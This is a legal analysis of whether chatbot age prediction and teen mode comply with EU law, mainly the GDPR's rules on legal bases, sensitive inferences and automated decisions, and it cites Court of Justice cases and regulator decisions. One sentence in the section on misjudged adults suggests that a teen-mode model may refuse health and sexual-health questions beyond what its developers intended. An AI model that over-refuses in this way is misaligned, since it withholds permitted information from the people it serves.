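Article 6(1)(f) GDPR allows processing that a controller needs for its own legitimate interests or someone else's, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override them. The EDPB's guidelines on this legal basis, which became final on 10 November 2026, set out three conditions for relying on it. The controller must meet all three, and should assess and document them before it starts processing.

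The first condition is a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective". Protecting a 15-year-old from harmful advice easily qualifies. A&O Shearman's *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft Guidelines on legitimate interest* (2024) discusses a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association, in which the Court of Justice held that no statute has to mention the interest. The provider of a chatbot that falls outside Article 28 can therefore still rely on this basis. However, the provider must tell users what the interest is. In *Mousse*, the Court held that the railway could not rely on an interest it had not stated when it collected the data.

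The second condition, necessity, is met only if no less restrictive method would reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively. Asking for a date of birth is less restrictive, but it does not identify a 15-year-old who lies. Comparing two versions of age prediction is harder. Suppose software that uses only the account's age and active hours identifies 80% of minors, and adding conversation topics raises this to 82%. The provider would struggle to justify analysing everyone's conversations for two percentage points, but it would have a serious argument if the topics raised the figure to 95%. OpenAI learns from running its system which signals improve accuracy, so it should be able to produce such figures, at least for a regulator.

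The third condition is a balancing test, in which the provider must weigh the interest against the effect on users and their reasonable expectations, taking account of any safeguards. Article 6(1)(f) gives users' interests special weight "where the data subject is a child", and *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, includes the same emphasis in its definition of the assessment. A complaint about age prediction in ChatGPT would probably end up with the Commission, because OpenAI's controller for European users is a Dublin company.

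The child's interests are on both sides of this balance. Teen mode may protect the 15-year-old from dangerous advice, but the software has to study the same child's private conversations to switch it on. In its 2024 draft guidelines on legitimate interests, the EDPB accepted that a controller could use this basis where its interests coincide with the child's, but said the child's should generally prevail where they conflict. CIPL (2024), a policy centre whose members are companies, asked the EDPB to acknowledge more clearly that legitimate interests are a viable basis for processing children's data when the processing is in the child's best interests and has safeguards, including robust age verification where appropriate. This argument supports protecting a child once the provider has found one, but it does less to justify the search, because most of the people whose accounts the software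 examines are adults.

For the 34-year-old, the *Meta* judgment is the best guide. The Court found that Facebook's users could not reasonably expect the company to process so much of their data for personalised advertising without their consent, and that this could make them feel their private lives were being continuously monitored. It also doubted that Facebook's interest in improving its product could override users' rights, particularly those of children. A provider predicting age has a stronger case than Facebook did, because child safety is a weightier interest than advertising revenue or product improvement, and because the provider uses data from one service, while Facebook used data from much of the web. But people tell chatbots things they would never post on Facebook.

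Whether a provider has a legal basis will probably depend on how it designs the system. It has a good chance if it uses a few signals unrelated to content, discards the scores and gives misjudged adults an easy way to correct the mistake, but probably not if it searches months of conversations for clues. Reusing the age estimate for other purposes would count heavily against any provider. The EDPB's objection to profiling through age assurance extends to personalised advertising. Using the estimate to switch advertisements off, as OpenAI does for teenagers, is much easier to defend than using it to choose which ones to show.

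### OpenAI's two bases and the right to object

OpenAI's privacy policy for Europe gives two alternative legal bases for estimating users' ages. The first is a legal obligation, though OpenAI does not identify the law. Where it is "not under a specific legal obligation", the company relies on the legitimate interests of itself, third parties and society. The policy also covers the United Kingdom and Switzerland, so the obligation may differ from country to country.

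The wording gives OpenAI flexibility but leaves users unsure of their rights. Under Article 21(1) GDPR, people can object at any time, on grounds relating to their particular situation, to profiling based on legitimate interests. The controller must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override theirs or needs the data for legal claims. The person can demand that it restrict the use of the data until the objection is resolved. None of this applies to processing based on a legal obligation. OpenAI's help page gives an email address for objections to age prediction, without limiting those objections to a particular legal basis. The policy, however, provides a right to object only where OpenAI relies on legitimate interests or uses data for direct marketing.

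Suppose the 34-year-old writes that she uses the chatbot to talk about her cancer treatment and does not want software to analyse those conversations for signs of her age. That is a ground relating to her particular situation. OpenAI would normally have a month to reply and would have to show grounds that outweigh hers. A general statement that child safety is important would not be enough. OpenAI could point out that the 15-year-old can send the same email, and that a system anyone can leave on request would not find many minors. That is reasonable, but OpenAI could still accept part of her objection, for instance by excluding the content of her conversations and predicting her age from her hours of use alone. Telling her to verify her age with Persona would not settle the objection, since Article 21 does not make the right to object conditional on handing over a passport.

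Article 21(4) also requires the controller to bring this right explicitly to users' attention, separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them. Putting an address in a help article that users have to find for themselves would be a poor way to do this.

The Court of Justice held in *Mousse* that a person's right to object to processing has no bearing on whether the processing is necessary. If examining everyone's conversations is not necessary, a provider cannot make it lawful by offering an opt-out.

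### When the signals come from the user's device

A valid basis under the GDPR may not be enough if the provider takes its signals from the user's phone or computer, because Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive also requires consent. The only two exceptions are for purely technical transmission and for services the user has explicitly requested. Legitimate interests and legal obligations do not replace consent under this rule.

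Most of the signals OpenAI names would not trigger this rule, because the account's age, the messages and the times they arrived are all in the provider's own records. Consent becomes an issue when the app queries the device, for example for its settings, identifiers or installed apps. The exception for requested services is hard to invoke because neither user asked for an age estimate. If the app has already read the phone's language setting to display menus the user asked for, using that setting to guess the user's age is a new purpose that the exception does not obviously cover.

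OpenAI's help page doesn't mention device signals, but its privacy policy lists device information and cookies among the data OpenAI may use for a broad group of purposes, including estimating age. It is unclear whether OpenAI uses them for that purpose.

The rule can have the odd result of requiring consent for the method that reveals far less about the user. A provider needs no consent under the directive to analyse the topics of a year's conversations on its own servers, but it probably does to read a single setting from the phone. This affects OpenAI's suggestion that chatbots could get users' ages from the operating system, because an app that reads "under 18" from the phone is accessing information on a device. Unless the exception for requested services applies, the provider needs consent that meets the GDPR's standard, and the 15-year-old can refuse it.

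## What changes when the inferred trait is sensitive, such as health or sexual orientation?

Article 9(1) GDPR prohibits the processing of data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. A provider that processes any of this "special category" data needs an exception under Article 9(2) as well as a legal basis under Article 6. Legitimate interests, the legal basis most providers would probably choose for predicting ages, is not one of the exceptions.

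Article 9's closed list of sensitive data does not include age, so a provider that predicted age only from the age of the account and the hours of use would rarely have to think about Article 9. That changes when the software also uses conversations. The 34-year-old has written about her cancer treatment, and the 15-year-old may have asked how to come out to their parents. If the age model uses those messages, the provider is processing data about health and sexual orientation, even though it is only trying to predict age.

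Reducing the messages to topics first helps only partly. "Homework" is a harmless label, but "cancer treatment" attached to an account is health data.

The provider also needs an exception for the chatbot to process a sensitive message in order to answer it. But someone who asks about chemotherapy knows that the chatbot will process her question and wants it to, while she may not know that other software is using the question to guess her age.

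### From a partner's name to a pharmacy order

Three judgments of the Court of Justice have extended Article 9 beyond explicitly sensitive data to data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact.

*OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of bodies receiving public money to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A reader who learns that a man's partner is called Jonas can deduce the man's sexual orientation, even though a name is not sensitive in itself.

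The Court read Article 9 as covering facts that come to light only through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction", which is a kind of operation language models are good at. The article refers to data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs but "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, and "concerning" suggests a more direct link between the data and the trait. The Court still treated both groups the same way, partly because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal".

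A year later, in the *Meta* case, the Court of Justice applied the same approach to Facebook's tracking of its users across the web. It considered that a visit to another website or app could by itself reveal sensitive information, even if the user typed nothing. It also interpreted the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" narrowly, limiting it to data that users have deliberately chosen, knowing what the settings do, to open to an unlimited number of people. A private conversation with a chatbot fails that test, though one that its user knowingly published through an open link might pass.

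*Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), decided in October 2024, went furthest. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines on Amazon, and a competitor sued. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), the customer's name, the delivery address and the details of the medicine together are health data. The Court considered it immaterial that the customer might have been buying for somebody else. It is enough that the medicines are meant for the customer "only with a certain degree of probability", as Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* translates the judgment. According to Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision*, the Advocate General, who advises the Court before it decides, had taken the opposite view.

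If ordering an antihistamine reveals something about a person's health, asking about losing five kilos may too. The link is weaker because many healthy people want to lose weight, but a conversation usually contains much more information than a single order. The user might later mention a thyroid condition or an eating disorder.

In *Lindenapotheke*, the Court also held that member states may let a company's competitors sue it over GDPR infringements as unfair commercial practices. In a country that allows this, a rival chatbot provider could challenge an age prediction system without waiting for a regulator.

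### Grindr and Xandr

Norwegian authorities have shown that indirect inference can lead to penalties. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR through the European Economic Area. In January 2020 the Norwegian Consumer Council filed complaints against Grindr, a dating app aimed at gay, bi, trans and queer people, and five advertising technology companies.

Norway's data protection authority fined Grindr NOK 65 million for sharing data that identified people to advertisers as users of the app, though the data did not state anyone's sexual orientation. Grindr lost before the Privacy Appeals Board, the Oslo District Court and, in October 2025, the Court of Appeal, according to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Grindr loses appeal* (2025). The appeals board reasoned that a Grindr user "very likely" belongs to a sexual minority, according to Sourcepoint's *Norway DPA's privacy fine against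 Grindr affirmed on appeal*. The District Court held that being a registered Grindr user is information about a person's sexual relationships or orientation. To show how sensitive the data are, heise online's *Data protection* mentions an American organisation that wanted to use Grindr data to report gay priests to the Catholic Church.

Grindr relied on its users' consent as a defence. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld NOK 65 million fine against Grindr*, the court rejected this defence because users had to consent in order to use the service, which left them no real choice, and because the seven-and-a-half-page privacy policy was unclear about who would receive which data.

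On 2 October 2026 the Norwegian authority fined one of the recipients, Xandr, an advertising company now owned by Microsoft. Xandr ran auctions for advertising space in the app. It had processed at least each person's use of Grindr, advertising identifier and IP address, which the authority treated as data concerning sexual orientation (EDPB, *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing*, 2026). Xandr had relied on the invalid consent that Grindr collected. The authority held that each joint controller must check for itself that consent is valid and covers its own processing.

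The decision covers July 2018 to April 2020. Rijo (2026), in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*, reports that Xandr argued it was only following Grindr's instructions. The authority answered that the company made its own decisions about the data and profited from them. It also found that Xandr had deleted documentation about this processing while it knew it was under investigation. Xandr could still appeal when the decision became public.

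Both cases concern advertising, where sharing sensitive data is hardest to justify, but their reasoning also applies to chatbots. On a chatbot built for people with HIV or for gay teenagers, a user's account is special category data even if the user has written nothing. If such an app passes conversations to an outside firm that estimates users' ages and also uses the data for its own purposes, that firm cannot assume the app obtained valid consent.

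### Intent, error and the mixed chat log

In *Meta* the Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies whether or not the controller is "acting with the aim of obtaining" sensitive information, so a provider cannot avoid it by saying that it wanted only a user's age and not to know about their cancer. Taken literally, this rule is very broad. Every email service stores messages about illness, and few ask each user for explicit consent to do so. Lawyers and regulators have therefore looked for a limit, and Barczentewicz concludes in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2* that special category data remains a difficult issue for digital services.

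The EDPB has suggested a possible limit to Article 9 in another field, the automated collection of web pages to train AI models. It starts from *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 judgment on people who wanted Google to remove search results linking to sensitive information about them. The Court held that Article 9 applies to a search engine, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice meant Google had to act when someone asked. In its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the EDPB accepts that this reasoning can be relevant to sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally, if the developer takes measures to prevent its collection and dissemination. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* describes this as a distinction between intentional processing, which always needs an exception from Article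 9(2), and unintended "residual" processing, which is not necessarily unlawful without one.

The concession is narrow. The EDPB's press release, reprinted in Europrivacy's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI*, emphasises that there is "no general exemption" from Article 9 and that controllers must assess each case individually. Among the conditions that Pinsent Masons, a law firm, draws from the guidelines are that the processing must resemble that of a search engine and that the controller must not collect sensitive data intentionally. The EDPB adopted the text in July 2026 as a draft for consultation. (A proposed amendment would write an exemption for incidental sensitive data in AI into Article 9 itself, as discussed below.)

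This reasoning applies poorly to age prediction. The guidelines cover data from outside sources and expressly exclude an organisation's own data, such as its users' conversations. A company that scrapes billions of pages cannot easily know what each one contains, whereas a chatbot provider can use its model to detect in a fraction of a second whether a message is about an illness. The provider's "capabilities" are therefore much greater than Google's were in 2019. A provider that uses topics as a signal has also chosen to examine what people write about, so it would find it hard to call the sensitive topics residual.

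Article 9 of the GDPR applies even when an inference is wrong, because the Court of Justice held in *Meta* that it makes no difference whether the information revealed is correct. If software labels a user as depressed and she is not, the label is still health data. The rule makes sense because someone can lose a job over a false label as easily as over a true one.

It remains unclear how probable the inference must be. *Lindenapotheke* requires "a certain degree" of probability but gives no figure. A user who asks when Ramadan begins may be Muslim, or a teacher planning an exam. Advocate General Rantos, whose opinion in *Meta* is quoted in JD Supra's *CJEU Advocate General issues opinion*, doubted whether it was relevant, or always possible, to separate an interest in a subject from membership of the group concerned. But without some threshold, almost any data would count as sensitive. An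 account that goes inactive every Friday at sunset might belong to an observant Jew, yet nobody seriously proposes treating all login times as religious data. The *Meta* judgment left the German court to determine whether the data "actually" allowed sensitive information to be revealed, which suggests that a remote possibility is not enough.

A chat history usually mixes ordinary and sensitive messages, such as two hundred about spreadsheets and one about an abortion. In *Meta* the Court held that if a company collects a mixed set of data "en bloc", without being able to separate the items at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Chat messages arrive one by one with a time attached, so a provider can separate them better than Facebook could separate browsing data. It could, for instance, filter out messages about health, sex, religion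 and politics before the age model receives the rest. The filter has to process the sensitive messages to remove them, so on a strict reading the infringement has already happened. But a filter that discards those messages and records nothing does much less harm than a model that learns from them, and a regulator would probably count the effort in the provider's favour.

If the provider uses sensitive messages anyway, explicit consent is the most plausible exception. But it works no better than ordinary consent does under Article 6, because a 15-year-old who gave a false birth date will refuse. Conversation topics are therefore the hardest signal for a provider to use legally, and they would have to be much more useful than other signals to justify using them.

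### Detecting distress and suicide risk

Age prediction produces sensitive data as a by-product, whereas software that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts is designed to infer something about a person's mental health. This is also the kind of sensitive profiling that many people would most want a chatbot to do.

AI providers already infer health information from users' conversations. In December 2025 Anthropic described a classifier that scans active conversations with Claude for signs that a user may be at risk of suicide or self-harm, and a banner with helpline details that appears when it finds them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, a figure it could only have obtained by analysing conversations at scale. When OpenAI's software detects that a teenager with a linked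 parental account may be in acute distress, trained staff review the case and may notify the parents.

Software that looks for users at risk of suicide will often flag the wrong people, because few users are at risk. Suppose that 0.15% of a service's users are at risk, and that a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of a million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 and wrongly flag almost 10,000, so about 88% of the flags would be wrong. A banner with a telephone number does little harm to a novelist who is writing a suicide scene, but a message to her parents or a visit from the police could do much more. All 11,000 or so flagged users would have a mental health flag on their accounts, at least for a while.

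Explicit consent, under Article 9(2)(a), is the most obvious exception. A provider could ask at registration whether the user wants it to watch for signs of crisis and whom it should contact. This respects the wishes of users who would rather talk about dark thoughts without triggering a response, but it leaves them without that protection in a crisis. Users can also withdraw consent when they most need help. According to the *Meta* judgment, Article 9 protects sensitive information about any person, not only the user. A user's consent therefore does not cover his sister when he writes that she has stopped eating and talks about dying.

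The GDPR allows sensitive data to be processed to protect someone's vital interests, but only if the person is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent", and a person who is typing messages can usually give or refuse consent. Someone who has just written that they have taken an overdose might qualify, but scanning everyone's messages in case one says this is harder to justify. In *Meta*, the Court considered vital interests as a legal basis. It noted that the GDPR's recitals give epidemics and natural disasters as examples, and held that a commercial social network cannot rely on vital interests "absolutely and in a purely abstract and preventive manner". The judgment was about Facebook's collection of data from across the web, which had little to do with saving lives, so a narrow suicide detector might have a stronger case, although it would still be preventive.

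The third candidate is Article 9(2)(g), which allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Preventing suicide surely qualifies. But the exception applies only when the processing is based on an EU or national law that is proportionate and provides "suitable and specific measures" to protect the people concerned, so a company can't rely on it without such a law. Article 35 of the DSA lists tools that help minors obtain support among the measures the largest services might take, but it doesn't mention health data or set safeguards for it.

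An EU country could pass a law modelled on part of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, which was passed while the UK was still in the EU. The Act allows organisations to process special category data to protect children, and adults at risk, from physical, mental or emotional harm, but only where the person cannot consent, the organisation cannot reasonably be expected to obtain consent, or asking for consent would defeat the purpose. Until a country has such a law, a provider that scans conversations there without explicit consent is taking a legal risk, even though most people would approve of what it is trying to do.

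How large the risk is depends on what happens after detection. If the chatbot recognises a desperate message, replies with a helpline number and keeps no separate record, the provider has processed the message for little more than the user's own purpose in writing it. A risk score that stays on the account for months is much harder to defend, and so is a disclosure to other people. (The AI Act has separate rules on recognising emotions from biometric data, which come up below.)

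### Why Facebook left Europe out

Facebook faced this problem years before chatbot developers did. In November 2017, it announced that it was extending its suicide detection software beyond the United States. The software looked for warning signs in posts, live videos and friends' replies, since comments such as "Are you ok?" were strong indicators. Reviewers examined the cases it found and could alert the emergency services. Facebook reported more than 100 such alerts in the preceding month. The company wrote that the service would eventually be available worldwide, "except the EU".

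The announcement gave no reason for the omission, which TechCrunch, a technology news site, attributed to the GDPR's rules on profiling people from sensitive information. The GDPR did not apply until the following May, and the directive it replaced had prohibited processing health data since 1995, as the legislation quoted in *OT* shows. The GDPR mainly added the threat of fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

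Three years later Facebook brought part of the system to Europe. In November 2020 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced that the software would start to find posts about suicide and self-harm in the EU and make them less visible or remove them automatically. Elsewhere the software also passed such posts to reviewers who could send help. It would not do so in the EU, and the company was still discussing that step with the Irish Data Protection Commission. Sending help raised the question of health data most directly because it requires a judgment about the author's mental state, whereas hiding a post is a decision about content.

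Critics of the GDPR can reasonably cite this as a case where privacy law may have led to deaths. Nobody has shown how many, because there is no good evidence on how often the alerts prevented a suicide. Legislators could have allowed the alerts at any time by passing the kind of law Article 9(2)(g) requires.

### When a selfie becomes biometric data

Data about a person's face can count as biometric data, which the GDPR defines as the product of technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. Article 9 covers biometric data only if the controller uses them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. Recital 51 adds that photographs are not automatically biometric data.

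Software that estimates age from a selfie converts the face into a set of numbers and calculates a probable age from them, which it can do without identifying the person. If the provider, or the company it hires, does not compare the image or the numbers with anything and deletes both afterwards, the purpose is not identification and the prohibition does not apply. The image is still personal data, so the provider needs a legal basis under Article 6.

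Comparing faces changes the legal position. When Persona asks an adult for a selfie and an identity document and checks that the faces match, it is confirming who the person is. That is biometric identification in the sense of Article 9, and explicit consent is the natural exception. The same would be true if a company compared each new selfie with earlier ones to catch one person verifying several accounts for others. Users cannot see whether or how their faces are being compared, so the provider has to explain this before taking the picture.

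A provider can design its system so that less strict rules apply. Lueks and colleagues argue that EU law as a whole pushes developers towards age estimation that happens locally or only once, and away from central databases of identity documents. If the user's phone estimates age from their face and sends only the result "over 18", the provider receives no face image that it could misuse.

On the broadest reading of *OT*, any selfie would reveal special category data, because a face can suggest ethnic origin and a headscarf can suggest religion. Recital 51 supports a narrower reading for photographs in general, and there is a good argument that a system that estimates only age falls outside Article 9. That argument would be weaker if the developer sorted faces by ethnicity, even for a good reason such as testing for bias.

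### A right to reasonable inferences

Article 9 covers only listed categories of data. A provider may therefore need explicit consent to infer that a user has asthma, but not to infer that she is gullible, lonely or close to bankruptcy, though many people would mind those inferences more. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, proposes a different approach. It argues that data protection law concentrates on the data that go into an analysis and gives people little control over the conclusions. It attributes this partly to the Court of Justice, which had held in earlier cases that data protection law was not meant to ensure that decisions about people are accurate.

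Their right would apply to "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that threaten privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but are still used for important decisions. Before using one, a controller would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference and why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and show that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could challenge the inference afterwards.

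Applied to age prediction, the first question would be whether late-night use or a conversation about a break-up is an acceptable clue to someone's age. The second, whether age is relevant to the purpose, is easy to answer because age is plainly relevant to protecting minors. OpenAI would struggle to answer the third, whether the predictions are reliable, in public because it has published no error rates. The proposal would therefore give users a reason, which they now lack, to trust the software's guess about them.

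Not everyone agrees that a new right is necessary. Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2020 that the GDPR's principle of accuracy already applies to opinions about people. On that view, a user could demand correction of a baseless inference under present law. The three judgments on Article 9 have also made part of the 2019 analysis outdated, since the Court now gives inferences about sensitive traits the same protection as sensitive facts.

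A more basic problem is that reasonableness protects people mainly against unreliable inferences. Software that detected suicidal thoughts or homosexuality with 99% accuracy would pass the reliability test, yet it would be far more dangerous if misused than software that guessed. Wachter and Mittelstadt's first two conditions are meant to address this, but somebody has to decide which inferences are "acceptable", and legislators and courts would disagree about that as much as they do now. The proposal has not become law. Its requirement for evidence of reliability would be most useful for traits outside Article 9, such as age, where the law permits the inference and the main danger to users is that it is wrong.

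## Is moving a user into teen mode an automated decision, and what can a misjudged user do?

Article 22(1) GDPR gives people a right not to face decisions that software makes alone, for example by profiling them, if the decisions have legal effects for them or affect them "similarly significantly". Moving the 34-year-old into teen mode may be such a decision. If it is, the provider needs a legal basis and also one of three exceptions, which do not include legitimate interests. The 34-year-old can then ask how the software reached its conclusion and, in most cases, have a person review it.

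The word "right" makes the rule sound as if it applied only on request. The Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the credit agency in the case, that Article 22(1) is "a prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody invokes it. A provider therefore needs to know before it launches a teen mode whether the switch falls under Article 22. (A proposed rewording of the article comes up below.)

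### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA calculates how likely people in Germany are to repay a loan. OQ, the woman who brought the case, was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the decisions.

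The Court held that Article 22(1) applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" where the score was too low. The Court of Justice concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law forum, notes that this conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks behave.

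The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

OpenAI both predicts a ChatGPT user's age and acts on the prediction, so there is no such gap. The link between prediction and action is also closer than in *SCHUFA*, because OpenAI describes the switch to teen mode as automatic, and it would be hard to argue that no decision takes place. The judgment matters more for the homework app, if it buys its age scores from another firm. If the app restricts every pupil whose score is above a certain level, the scoring firm makes an Article 22 decision each time it calculates a score, provided that the effects are significant and the firm is a controller in its own right. This is so even though the firm has never dealt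 with the pupils.

### Adding a person to the process

A provider could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each switch, but the employee would have to make a real difference to the decision. The EDPB's 2025 draft guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR repeat earlier guidance that a controller cannot escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. They add, using the test from *SCHUFA*, that a decision is still solely automated if the reviewer draws strongly on the software's recommendation.

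OpenAI's help page mentions no reviewer at any stage. Anthropic reviews accounts flagged by its software before disabling them. If people do this review and sometimes overrule the software, Article 22 may not apply to those decisions, even though losing an account is much worse than being moved to a restricted version.

A large company could afford to review every case. In the earlier example of a service with a million accounts, the looser threshold flagged 135,000 of them. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 11,250 hours, or about seven full-time employees for a year. But the reviewers would need evidence, and the most informative evidence is the conversations. They would be reading the private messages of 135,000 people, two-thirds of them minors. Reviewing cases only when users ask intrudes on far fewer people.

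### How much does a misjudged adult lose?

The most difficult of the three conditions is that the effects must be significant, and *SCHUFA* does little to clarify it. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the Court did not have to say where the threshold lies. The EDPB's test, from 2018, is that the effects must be "sufficiently great or important to be worthy of attention". The decision must have the potential to significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, to have a prolonged or permanent impact or, at the extreme, to exclude people or discriminate against them.

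An adult who can no longer role-play a romance with a chatbot has lost some entertainment, but the account still works, other chatbots are available, and passing an age check restores the adult version. This looks minor compared with being refused a loan. If it were significant, many other kinds of personalisation would be too, and a rule written for serious cases would cover much of the internet. CIPL (2025) asked the EDPB not to extend its interpretation of the rules on automated decisions "beyond what is legally justified". The EDPB's report on the consultation also records objections to applying Article 22 to advertising, recommendations and the removal of illegal content.

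The EDPB responded to the criticism with a footnote, but its final guidelines still accept that selecting content for a user may be an Article 22 decision, notably where it can have "serious consequences for individuals". The draft gave job and housing recommendations as examples. A chatbot in teen mode restricts users more than a recommendation system does, because a recommendation system usually lets them find other items by searching.

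A misjudged user also loses more when they need information. Suppose the 34-year-old asks how chemotherapy will affect her sex life, or a 19-year-old who has been raped asks what a forensic examination involves. An evasive answer could affect what they do next, and they may have asked a chatbot because they could not face asking a person. OpenAI's list of restricted content includes sexual role play but not sexual health, so its teen mode should answer both questions. But the list only gives examples, and a model trained to be careful with teenagers may refuse more than its developers intended.

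The EDPB's statement on age assurance tends towards the stricter view. The EDPB holds that fully automated age assurance can produce legal effects, for example on freedom of expression, or at least affect people in a similarly significant way, depending on the content or service. The claim about legal effects is debatable, because a private company does not normally owe its users an answer to every question. A legal effect is easier to show when a provider closes an account, because this ends a contract.

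How long the impact lasts also matters. It is brief for a user who verifies their age within ten minutes, but a user who refuses to photograph a passport may stay in teen mode for years, which is a prolonged impact by any interpretation.

The same switch can therefore be trivial for one adult and serious for another, and a provider could not tell in advance which users would be seriously affected without examining them even more closely. A teen mode that only removes role play probably falls outside Article 22. If it also restricts information about health or sex, Article 22 probably applies to at least some users. The provider would then be wise to treat every switch as an Article 22 decision.

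### Three exceptions that fit badly

Article 22(2) allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Consent doesn't work here, just as it didn't work as a legal basis, because a 15-year-old who lied about their age can refuse it.

The provider of a general chatbot is also unlikely to succeed with the contract exception, because the chatbot can work without knowing the user's age. A provider that admits only adults has a better argument, since it has to assess a customer's age before accepting them. It would still have to show why the decision must be fully automated when an employee could check the flagged accounts.

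That leaves authorisation by law. In *SCHUFA*, the Court emphasised that the authorising law must itself contain safeguards, including sound statistical methods, measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination, and at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the decision. Article 28(1) of the DSA requires platforms to protect minors, but it contains none of these safeguards and does not mention automated decisions.

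After the consultation, the EDPB changed its guidelines to recognise that content moderation serves a substantial public interest and that the DSA provides suitable safeguards for it within the meaning of Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR, according to its report. Providers might rely on this change, but those safeguards were designed for a different situation. Under Article 17 of the DSA, for instance, a service must give users a statement of reasons when it restricts them because something they posted is illegal or breaks its terms. The 34-year-old has posted nothing objectionable and is in teen mode only because the software classified her as a teenager.

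A member state could pass a law on age prediction with its own safeguards. The law would have to respect the GDPR's other principles and could not fix the balance between the provider's and the users' interests in advance. It would also have to cover the prediction itself, not only the restricted version of the chatbot. The German court in *SCHUFA* had serious doubts about Germany's law on credit scoring, partly because the law regulated how companies use a score and not how they calculate it.

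Without such a law, a provider whose teen mode has significant effects may have no exception to rely on. It could reduce the effects, for example by giving adults and teenagers equally complete answers about health, or it could involve people in the decision.

Even when one of the three exceptions applies, Article 22(4) allows a provider to base the decision on sensitive ("special category") data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law serving a substantial public interest permits it. In either case, suitable safeguards must also be in place. If the label "cancer treatment" helped determine the 34-year-old's age category, the provider would have to meet these requirements too.

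### Recital 71 and the children it protects

Recital 71 says that a decision of this kind "should not concern a child". Moving a user into teen mode concerns a child whenever the age prediction is correct, so a literal reading would let a provider restrict only the adults it had misjudged.

The EDPB avoids this absurdity by accepting exceptions in limited circumstances, such as when an automated decision is necessary to protect children's welfare. Moving the 15-year-old to a safer version of the chatbot is a good example, provided it really is safer. Closing the account is harder to justify on this ground because the 15-year-old might move to a service with weaker protections.

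A welfare purpose overcomes only the objection in the recital, which is not binding. The provider still needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). The EDPB also asks for alternatives, ways to seek redress and, where applicable, human intervention, all with information suited to children. These safeguards can matter even to minors the software has classed correctly. A 17-year-old might accept the age category and still argue that a chatbot should not treat them like a 13-year-old.

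### What the 34-year-old can ask for

A misjudged adult first has to find out that they are in teen mode. OpenAI sends an email and shows a prompt when it moves an account out of the adult version, but it describes no such notice for new users who start in teen mode because the software has too little information about them. These users may have to look up their age category in the settings. According to the EDPB, before services process any data to check users' ages, they must tell users how to challenge an incorrect decision.

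The 34-year-old can then request her data under Article 15, whether or not Article 22 applies. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice confirmed that this right covers profiles a company generates itself. She could therefore ask for the probability score, the date of the prediction and any topic labels attached to her account, as well as the category shown in her settings. She can only get what the provider still has, so if it discards the scores, which is otherwise good practice, she has less to examine if she challenges the result. Keeping the record for a few weeks after each switch and then deleting it would be a reasonable compromise.

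Article 16 gives her the right to have inaccurate data corrected. This covers the category "under 18", which is false and which the provider treats as a fact about her. The score is harder to challenge, because the provider can reasonably argue that "70% likely to be under 18" is what the software calculated, and that such an estimate can be accurate even though she is an adult. The correction also has to last. If she helps her son with his homework every evening, next month's prediction may well be wrong in the same way, so the provider would have to exempt her account or make the correction permanent.

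Article 18 lets her demand that the provider restrict its use of the data while it checks a disputed category. Taken literally, this would suspend teen mode for anyone who disputed their age, including the 15-year-old. The article makes exceptions for protecting another person's rights and for important public interests, but it is unclear whether the general aim of protecting children is enough to keep a particular user who may be an adult in teen mode.

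### The explanation owed to her

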